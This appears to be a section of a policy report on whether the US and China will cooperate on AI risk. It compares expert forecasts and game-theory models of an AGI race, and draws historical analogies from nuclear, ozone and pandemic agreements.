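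Other former officials also favour early talks, for different reasons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) draws on his four years as President Biden's national security adviser to argue that the governments should start now because agreements take so long to negotiate. Even the one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year, partly because Chinese officials were wary of American proposals to reduce risk and partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

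*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She says talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its weaknesses and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade Americans who oppose cooperation, but it would also confirm the fears of Chinese experts who, according to Geopolitechs, suspect that joint tests could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies.

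Chris McGuire, who doubts that China would keep its commitments, wants more from the talks. According to The Standard, McGuire has nonetheless written that these risks will require cooperation in the long term. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as wanting agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". They think this mistakes the dialogue for an arms control negotiation. McGuire's position is consistent with distrust of China, because if China will not keep its word, an exchange of good intentions is worth little, and only limits that the United States can check are worth having.

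Chan, whose position is between McGuire's and Sheehan's, sees joint guidelines and an emergency line as feasible but does not expect a treaty soon. In a New York Times article summarised in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Chan writes that Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party than about AI threatening humanity. The two governments will struggle to find common ground without some basic understanding of each other's fears. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, likewise told VOA that a conversation about risks was the most realistic short-term goal.

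Most of these Americans want to keep chip export controls out of the talks, including McGuire, who wants tighter controls. A May 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment says Washington should refuse to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, as it refused in 2024. Sheehan would walk away if chips were all China wanted, because a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. But Geopolitechs reports that American chip restrictions are among the main things Chinese policymakers and companies want to discuss. Excluding chips may keep bargaining out of the talks, but it also removes one of Beijing's reasons to attend.

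Chinese scholars have also asked for practical arrangements. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quotes two researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to name the responsible departments, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo wanted a channel for AI crises with clear conditions for using it. These proposals closely resemble American ones. But China Daily is a state newspaper, and the article appeared during Xi's visit to Washington, so the experts it quoted were unlikely to dwell on what might go wrong.

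A commentary from Tsinghua CISS is more critical of Beijing. It notes that China had not publicly set out its aims for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts fear that Congress or a future president would undo an agreement after China had made real concessions. These fears closely resemble McGuire's doubts about Beijing, and the lapse of the Geneva dialogue after a change of president gives them some support.

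### Who says it takes an incident

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, says most plainly that cooperation may require an incident. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, published shortly before the September summit, Jiang expected the two governments to take steps of their own and perhaps share more information, but thought they were unlikely to agree on concrete joint measures, such as a working group. "It might also need some accident or crisis," Jiang said.

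Jiang's "might" leaves open the possibility of agreement without a crisis, and "also" suggests that a crisis would be only one of the things needed. The article describes fresh accusations over distillation and narrowing room for consensus, so Jiang's reason was probably mistrust. Jiang did not say how serious the accident would have to be.

Two Americans, McGuire and Kitsch Liao, have come close to the same view. But McGuire considered waiting for an AI crisis a gamble, and when Liao predicted that it would take a catastrophic error to force a change, he was talking about military AI rather than terrorism or hacking.

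Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track II talks, argues that many turning points in technology governance came from shocks, such as the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, rather than from years of debate. Its author thought Mythos might be starting to play the same role in 2026. Mythos had not caused a disaster, so if it did revive the talks, a convincing demonstration can sometimes take the place of an accident, at least for getting officials to meet.

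The claim that an incident is necessary therefore rests on a hedged sentence from one scholar, a prediction about military AI, and a historical analogy. Many more people may believe it privately, and it may be true even if few defend it publicly, but this is too little support to call it the consensus of experts on US–China relations.

Far more analysts say in public that waiting would be a mistake. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, had low expectations of the September summit but wanted the leaders to start building channels they would need later. American participants in Track II talks told their Chinese counterparts that rules made after a catastrophe might come too late, according to Geopolitechs.

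Most of this is advice, and it doesn't contradict Jiang, because governments could need a disaster before they act even though acting earlier would be wiser.

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao gives a reason to doubt that an incident would help at all. If each country sees the other's AI as a threat, cooperation becomes politically difficult just when it is most needed. In a crisis, uncertainty about what happened could itself be destabilising. The analogy with past shocks such as Chernobyl leaves out this possibility, because everyone could see that Chernobyl was an accident. A government whose power grid failed might suspect an attack.

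### How the forecasts have fared

These experts have been better at explaining how talks fail than at predicting what the two presidents would announce. The table compares some of their judgments from 2026 with what had happened by 5 December.

| Judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July: a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too much to hope for in the next phase | The governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but published no red lines |
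| Jiang in Hindustan Times, September: concrete joint steps such as a working group are unlikely | The governments agreed to the channel, but announced no working group |
| Former officials in Kimmel's survey, September: nuclear risk is one of two topics with better than even odds | Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration on nuclear war in November that does not mention AI |
| McGuire in VOA, October: the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows | The governments have published no further written agreement on AI |

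The pessimists underestimated how quickly Trump and Xi would agree to an incident channel, but they may still be right to doubt that it will work. For example, the Asia Society roadmap points out that no single US agency is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or risk talks with China.

The former officials' doubts about CBRNe talks have also held up so far, since no AI text the two governments have agreed on mentions CBRNe weapons.

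Bessent expects officials to exchange methods of testing models. If they do, they will reach level 4 and show that the relationship allows more than McGuire estimated.

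## What game theory predicts about cooperation after an incident

Jiang thought cooperation might need a crisis, while Xiao feared that a crisis would make it harder. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what each view assumes. Two recent models of the US–China race differ on whether fear of a disaster can slow it. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In both, an incident matters because it raises the governments' estimate of how harmful a disaster would be.

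### A model in which fear helps

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a pace of development without knowing the other's choice. Each can hold back, or accelerate by spending less on safety. The model assumes that one of them will reach AGI first. The winner receives A and the loser a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

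A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it loses c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the gain, a country that expects its rival to hold back will want to hold back too.

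Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 20. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the two countries do | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival holds back | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back, its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

A country gains by breaking an agreement to hold back when c is 10 (70 against 60), but loses when c is 30 (50 against 60). An incident that moved both governments' estimates from 10 to 30 would therefore make such an agreement stable. The cost only has to exceed the 20 that a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, not the whole difference of 80 between winning and losing.

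The last two rows are less encouraging, because if the rival accelerates, a country does better by 20 if it accelerates too, however large c is. An incident can make restraint possible, but it may not be enough, because the countries may go on racing if each expects the other to. The model also assumes that both governments see the danger the same way. If Washington put c at 30 and Beijing still put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate, and Washington would expect this and accelerate too.

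The model doesn't support the claim that an incident is necessary either. Convincing test results could raise c without an incident. Even with c at 10, restraint becomes stable if the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 80 to below 40.

Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries choose whether to race or hold back in each round until AGI arrives, and earn some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is probably far off, these returns matter most. The countries can then sustain restraint if they earn more when both hold back than when both race, because each can threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats. The threat works only if each country can detect cheating, so the researchers stress verification.

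### A model in which fear makes no difference

The finance scholar David Tan reaches the opposite result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's two countries are already close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first (as the leader) or let the other do so (as the follower). The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
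- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, from 0 to 1.
- D is the damage that each country suffers if the AGI is unsafe.

The leader gets its share of the value if the AGI is safe, suffers the damage if it is not, and pays the cost either way:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower pays nothing to deploy, but suffers the same damage:

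F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country wants to go first when L is greater than F. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when they are set equal, leaving (1 − 2S)πV = I. Solving for V gives the deployment threshold, the value above which each country rushes to be first:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D isn't in this formula, which is why Tan expects a warning shot alone to change little.

A country that considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would ask whether L was greater than zero. This gives the break-even threshold:

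V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This one does rise with D. When V lies between the two thresholds, a country deploys although it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose more as the follower. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Its width is V_S − V_P, which grows as D grows. (The paper's proof writes the difference the other way round, which would make it negative, but the conclusion stands.)

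Take I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. The last two rows show the payoffs when V is 50.

| | D = 20 | D = 50 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment threshold, V_P | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Break-even threshold, V_S | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Width of the gap, V_S − V_P | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Leader's payoff, L | 5 | −10 | −35 |
| Follower's payoff, F | −10 | −25 | −50 |

Leading is better than following by 15 in every column. If an incident raised both governments' estimate of D from 50 to 100, they would see the race as far more dangerous, but neither would have a reason to leave it.

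Fear can even speed the race up. Suppose each country believes that its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. Going first now seems to reduce the risk of disaster as well as win the prize. With S at 0, the deployment threshold becomes:

V_P = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

The threshold falls from 20 to 10 when D is 50, and to 0 when D is 100. At that point a country would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An incident that each government blamed on the other's carelessness would strengthen this reasoning. If the safer country shared its methods and the rival's chance rose to 0.5, the threshold would return to 20. This is a reason to exchange test methods (level 4) even during a race.

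### Why the two models disagree

The models differ mainly in what each country expects of its rival. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. Abraham and colleagues also allow for both countries holding back. When a rival is sure to accelerate, c cancels out in their model, just as D does in Tan's.

The two results fit together if we add a third possibility to Tan's example, in which neither country deploys and both receive 0. When D is 20, the leader gets 5, so a country would deploy even if its rival promised to wait. When D is 50, the leader gets −10, so a country would rather wait, provided that its rival waits too. The same is true throughout Tan's suicide region, where each country deploys only because it doesn't trust the other to wait. An incident that raised D from 20 to 50 would not slow two countries that each expected the other to deploy, but it would give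 them a reason to keep an agreement not to deploy.

Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from AGI, the leader has time to wait. Near the end of the race, though, monitoring could backfire, because a country that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates how likely a disaster has to be before a joint pause becomes stable. A 10 percent chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Below that threshold each side would build regardless of what the other did, while above it each would pause if it were confident that the other would too. An incident could raise governments' estimates of the risk above the threshold, but each would still need to be confident that the other would pause, and the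 essay does not cover the politics of building that confidence.

Nobody has measured c, D or S, and the numbers in these examples are invented, so the models can't predict how likely cooperation is after an incident. They do show that making governments more afraid is not enough to produce cooperation if each still expects the other to go ahead.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Tan's result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower kept 40 percent of the value (S = 0.4), the deployment threshold would rise from 20 to 100. When D is 50, the gap between the thresholds would shrink from 50 to about 17, and it would close once the follower's share reached about 42 percent. Tan suggests a treaty to share the winner's gains. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to give up so much, but a follower might keep a large share without a treaty, by copying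 the leader or making better use of the technology.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that the winner of a race to AGI would not obviously gain a decisive advantage. The short lag Raschka measured for Chinese open-weight models suggests that a lead in today's AI isn't decisive. AGI could be different, particularly if it speeds up its own improvement.

Governments' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first may matter more than the actual advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also attributes the race to the expectation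 of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making the country more resilient, so that coming second would be less frightening.

An incident could change this belief in the wrong direction. If a leading American model broke into well-defended networks, Chinese officials might conclude that the country with the best AI could dominate the other, which would make S look smaller and the race more urgent. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had that effect on Americans in 1957. The US National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning Shots*, an essay on how institutions respond to shocks.

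Tan also assumes that a disaster harms both countries equally. This is reasonable for human extinction but not for the incidents that are likely to come first. If an AI system shuts down hospitals in the country that deployed it, that country bears most of the damage. Suppose the leader would lose 70 and the follower 50. With S at 0, the damage no longer cancels out, and the deployment threshold rises from 20 to 40. So an incident could make each government more careful with its own systems out of self-interest. Tan proposes to make the losses unequal deliberately, by requiring a developer to post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. That could work for companies within one country, but no authority could collect from both governments.

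Both models treat the United States and China as single decision-makers, but companies decide what to build, and officials within each government disagree. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls AI development, so a country that accelerated would gain less of a lead. Such a backlash could slow a race without any agreement between governments, though perhaps in only one country.

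Developers deploy AI repeatedly, releasing new models every few weeks or months, and they can withdraw a faulty model if they have not published its weights. Each government can therefore watch how the other behaves and respond, as in the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, so cautious first steps are less risky than a single choice about AGI.

### Misuse by third parties is a different game

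A government can keep racing and still want to stop terrorists from using its rival's AI models. The game-theory models of the race don't capture this. Abraham and colleagues include new biological and cyber weapons in the same term, c, as loss of control and war. Tan lists a biological attack by people using open models among the warning shots that would not stop the race. Tan may well be right, but the two governments could still cooperate to prevent the next attack.

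*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes the spread of hacking and virology skills to rogue actors from the danger of great-power conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several possible futures. It rates the risk of misuse as low if the US government builds advanced AI in a closed national project and high if companies keep developing it with little regulation, but it rates the risk of loss of control as high in both cases.

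When the threat is terrorism, neither country gains by going first, and each benefits from the other's safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost each country 4, and without them each expects to lose 10 from attacks. Suppose also that attackers can always switch to the less protected country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Safeguards then work only if both countries adopt them.

| Who adopts safeguards | First country's loss | Second country's loss |
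|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first | 14 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

With CBRN misuse, each country should adopt safeguards if it expects the other to. The size of the danger matters because each country's actions affect whether an attack happens. If both governments estimate the expected loss at 3, safeguards costing 4 are not worth adopting, even jointly. If an attack raises their estimate to 10, joint adoption becomes worthwhile. An incident is therefore more likely to advance cooperation on CBRN misuse than on the race.

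In practice, one country's safeguards would probably stop some attackers. If they prevented half of the expected loss, a country would save 5 by spending 4 and would need no agreement. This is the logic behind Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel".

The outlook is less favourable if each country's unprotected models cause a loss of 3 to itself and 3 to the other. Neither country would gain by spending 4 alone to save 3, even though each would save 6 if both did it. Each would prefer to rely on the other's efforts, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. An incident that raised the loss from 3 to 5 would solve the problem, since each country would then protect its models for its own benefit.

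Safety measures may also burden the two countries unequally. If China would lose 12 by restricting open-weight models, it would refuse even after an attack that made it expect to lose 10 otherwise. Screening DNA orders would burden both countries much less. The argument also holds only if both governments believe the attacker is a third party.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the US and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control to this game could create conditions for cooperation on stopping the spread of dangerous AI. In a 2025 RAND paper, Chase and Marcellino likewise argue that neither country can manage the risk of misuse alone.

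### Why a shared interest may still produce nothing

Even when both countries would gain from an agreement, officials have to notice the problem, have a proposal ready and be politically able to adopt it. The political scientist John Kingdon described these conditions in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He argued that problems, solutions and politics develop separately, and that governments can act when the three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes soon. An accident can open the window by drawing attention to a problem, but it doesn't supply the solution or the political support.

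For the two countries to cooperate, policy windows would have to open in Washington and Beijing at about the same time. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, political scientists have applied Kingdon's ideas to authoritarian states and international organisations, but most of the countries they have studied are in Europe or North America. The theory is therefore a less certain guide to a bargain between two rivals. Its most useful lesson is that somebody has to prepare the solution before the window opens. If a serious incident happened tomorrow, officials could take up the incident channel they have already announced much faster than a plan for inspecting training runs.

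Getting attention is also easier than getting a decision. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research that divides the process into two windows, one in which an issue reaches the agenda and another in which leaders adopt a policy. Vetoes and party politics matter more in the second. An incident might lead to a statement or a meeting (levels 1 and 2 on the scale of cooperation) but not to a working channel (level 3).

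Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, made Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event" more precise. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland reserves the term "potential focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Many AI incidents would not qualify. A hacked company may stay silent for weeks, and a government that catches a terrorist planning an attack with AI may keep the case secret.

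Events that qualify often change nothing. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy, because the opposing sides flood the debate with rival explanations and remedies. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution the following year. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely opens a window for new policy, and that experience of a problem usually has to build up first. A series of smaller AI incidents might therefore do more than one large one. The researchers also find that events have more influence when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, since this lets the people responsible blame chance. Washington and Beijing might therefore find it easier to cooperate after an accident that embarrassed neither government.

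*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its aims. American officials could cite an AI-enabled attack to call for tighter chip controls, while Chinese officials could cite the same attack to blame American hacking. Birkland also finds that events can break a deadlock or speed up a change that has already begun, but don't create new policies by themselves. The September agreement on an incident channel is such a change, so a new incident could plausibly speed it up.

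Researchers can judge an event's effects only afterwards. Birkland looked for them over the following two years. By that measure, the break-ins of summer 2026 could still help produce a working channel as late as summer 2028.

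## What past disasters and crises did to cooperation between rivals

In the best-known case of rivals cooperating after a shock, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. Both came well within Birkland's two years. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to two treaties even faster. But other disasters changed little, and most crises between the United States and China ended in unanswered calls or suspended talks.

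| Event | Harm | Was the cause clear? | What already existed | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Few deaths, but a risk of nuclear war | Yes | Proposals for a hotline; stalled test-ban talks | Hotline in 8 months, partial test ban in 9 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known deaths | Yes | A UN nuclear agency | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Expected harm to health worldwide | Not until 1988 | A general treaty on ozone | Binding limits in just over 2 years |
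| Chernobyl, 1986 | 31 early deaths; fallout across Europe | Yes | The same agency, with guidelines on accidents | Two treaties in 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | More than 160,000 people displaced | Yes | The same agency and a safety treaty | A non-binding declaration after nearly 4 years |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions of deaths | Disputed | The World Health Organization and its reporting rules | A treaty after 5 years, without the United States |

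### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how messages arrived late and Kennedy's advisers had to interpret contradictory letters from Khrushchev.

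The Cuban missile crisis made the United States and the Soviet Union willing to agree on a hotline without first settling general disarmament. Miller traces the idea to 1958, when it made no progress. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, both governments proposed better communication between leaders in the spring and summer of 1962, months before the crisis, but each included the proposal in a general disarmament plan that the other would not accept. In December 1962 the United States proposed agreeing on the link separately, and the two sides signed the agreement the following June.

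*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes a similar history for the test ban. Talks began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated. The talks stalled over inspections, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying, and collapsed in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which countries could detect from a distance without inspections. Moscow insisted instead on a complete ban.

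After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

This is the best evidence that a shock can make concrete cooperation more likely. The same two leaders considered nearly the same proposal 22 months apart, and the Soviets changed their answer. The Cuban missile crisis happened in between, but so did a record 178 nuclear tests in 1962, and Kimball and Boese also credit public anger over radioactive fallout. The U-2 affair is evidence in the other direction, because that incident between the two rivals ended the talks.

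The hotline is a level 3 agreement on the scale of cooperation, and the test ban reaches level 5 because each side could check the other's compliance. But the two sides reached level 5 only by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspectors, and those tests continued for three decades. Kennedy had to promise more of them to win the American military's support for the treaty, and much of the public pressure for a complete ban disappeared once the fallout had gone.

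The United States and the Soviet Union both sent and answered messages on the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to complain that American assurances about a ceasefire had proved wrong and to warn of a clash between the two powers. Miller concludes that governments can use a hotline for threats and false information as well as for reassurance.

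### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not officially notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for two days. By then other European governments were detecting the radiation, so the Soviet Union could not plausibly deny where it came from.

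In May the agency's board asked government experts to draft two treaties. Experts from about 60 countries did so by mid-August, and the agency's members adopted the treaties on 26 September. One, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, requires a country to tell the agency and neighbouring countries about an accident that may affect those neighbours. The other sets out how countries can ask for and give emergency help. The notification treaty came into force on 27 October, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

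The drafters could work so fast because most of the content already existed. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that from 1981 to 1984 the United States tried and failed to persuade other governments to negotiate a treaty on nuclear emergencies. Many saw it as interference in their own affairs. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 instead. The drafters built on these in 1986, but it took a disaster to make governments accept obligations.

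Accounts differ on the Soviet Union's role in the guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that it had helped draft the ones on reporting accidents, but an IAEA official told GAO that it had not taken an active part. Either way, the Soviet Union did not follow them. When a journalist asked whether a treaty would have made any difference, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

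The obligation has large gaps. A country must report an accident only if the release could cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, and the treaty does not define that phrase. France and Italy worried that the country where the accident happened would decide for itself whether a release qualified, and could delay as Moscow had. The United States had opposed a numerical threshold, arguing that officials would have to do difficult calculations with poor data in the first hours of an emergency. The nuclear powers also kept accidents with nuclear weapons out of the treaty, though they promised to report serious ones voluntarily.

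Austria, Finland and West Germany also wanted compulsory safety standards and inspections. Many governments refused, including the American one, which considered safety a national responsibility. So even after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and the West reached only level 3 on the scale. They agreed to warn and help one another, but did not agree to let anyone inspect their power stations.

The IAEA also helped informally. No treaty was in force, but Soviets and Americans already worked in the same building. About four days after the explosion, Soviet citizens working at the agency asked American colleagues where they could buy large quantities of a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust on the ground. The Americans named a US company, and the Soviets reportedly bought the film.

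### Three Mile Island, Fukushima and COVID-19

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania frightened Americans but released little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry founded a body in which power companies inspect one another. Other governments studied the accident and changed their training and emergency plans, but they negotiated no treaty because the harm had stayed in one country and the US government could fix the faults itself.

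There were some modest international effects. In 1982 the IAEA created teams that visit power stations by invitation and give confidential advice, and in 1983 it started a system for sharing incident reports. The United States already shared such reports with its allies and did not join until August 1986, four months after Chernobyl. After that accident, power companies around the world copied the American industry's system of mutual inspection. An accident that leads to no agreement can still produce methods that governments and companies adopt after a later one.

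In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station and, according to The Japan Times (2015), forced more than 160,000 people from their homes. Some governments again wanted stricter international rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China, India and the United States rejected early proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the main treaty on nuclear safety to require both old and new reactors to meet specific targets.

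The obstacle was the high cost to owners of upgrading old reactors. Swissinfo reported that American and Russian envoys worked together to stop the amendment, even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought relations between their countries to a post-Cold War low. In February 2015 the treaty's members adopted a declaration instead. According to the IAEA, the chair of the conference, Rafael Grossi, had proposed it when it became clear that they could not agree on the amendment.

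Rivals cooperated after Fukushima to prevent new obligations. Although they had an institution, a known cause and a finished text, the two largest nuclear powers judged that the rules would do them more harm than good. China had also opposed tougher rules. If an AI accident led other countries to demand inspections of frontier models, the United States and China might likewise find it easiest to agree to refuse.

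The SARS epidemic began in China and killed fewer than a thousand people in 2002 and 2003. It led the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), including the United States and China, to revise their binding health regulations in 2005. The regulations now require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

COVID-19 killed millions, but the WHO's members, who agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, did not adopt one until May 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the members left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to later talks, and the United States did not take part. Washington accused Beijing of hiding the outbreak, and the two governments still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. A larger disaster thus produced a slower and narrower agreement than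 a small one had, which suggests that a bigger incident is not always more likely to bring the two governments together.

### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. A common account is that governments acted because the world was alarmed when scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

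The dates don't fit this account very well. Two chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and 28 countries adopted a general treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. The treaty allowed the UN's environment agency to start negotiations on limits. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the treaty with making quick action possible.

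Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave the discovery a smaller role. He told the US Senate that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole alarming but an anomaly (Benedick, 2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. Elsewhere, Benedick wrote that scientists proved CFCs were responsible for the hole only in March 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. Governments then quickly strengthened the treaty.

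The ozone hole probably raised public concern, but governments were already negotiating. Industry's interests had also changed. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes and came to support international limits. The ozone case gives some support to the view that a shock speeds up agreement. It also counts against the view that governments must first suffer a disaster, because they accepted binding limits based on a forecast, before anyone had proved the damage.

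### Agreements without a disaster

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967, Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

Under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships must keep clear of one another, must not simulate attacks and must signal what they are about to do. Naval officers report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became much less common. The two navies kept meeting through the tense early 1980s, when most other contacts between their governments had broken down. According to Miller, the advantage of such arrangements is that navies can deal with mishaps themselves,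 without involving national leaders.

The agreement followed many small incidents rather than a disaster. Both navies had men and ships at risk, and both were at fault often enough that the rules did not single out either. This route to cooperation differs from the sudden shock of Cuba or Chernobyl, and it fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that experience of a problem usually has to build up first.

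In the early 1960s, the United States decided to share permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. This is better evidence that rivals can help each other without a disaster to prompt them. There had been accidents with nuclear weapons, but no unauthorised nuclear explosion. The Cuban missile crisis happened at about the same time and may have made American officials more willing to share, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

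RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that the exchange was possible because American and Soviet experts already knew one another. The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan, despite good reasons to do so, partly because of a lack of earlier contact. American officials also feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan's army to keep them ready for use.

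The locks were simple enough to explain in outline. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that more complex nuclear safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

Washington and Moscow also improved their hotline without another missile crisis. In 1971, negotiators working on arms limits agreed to add satellite links and reached a separate agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. FAS attributes this to concern about accidents and to new technology. Once a channel existed and officials met regularly, they could strengthen it in ordinary times. It is unclear whether the two governments would have created the hotline without the Cuban missile crisis.

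### Crises between the United States and China

The crises between Washington and Beijing look more like the U-2 affair than like Chernobyl.

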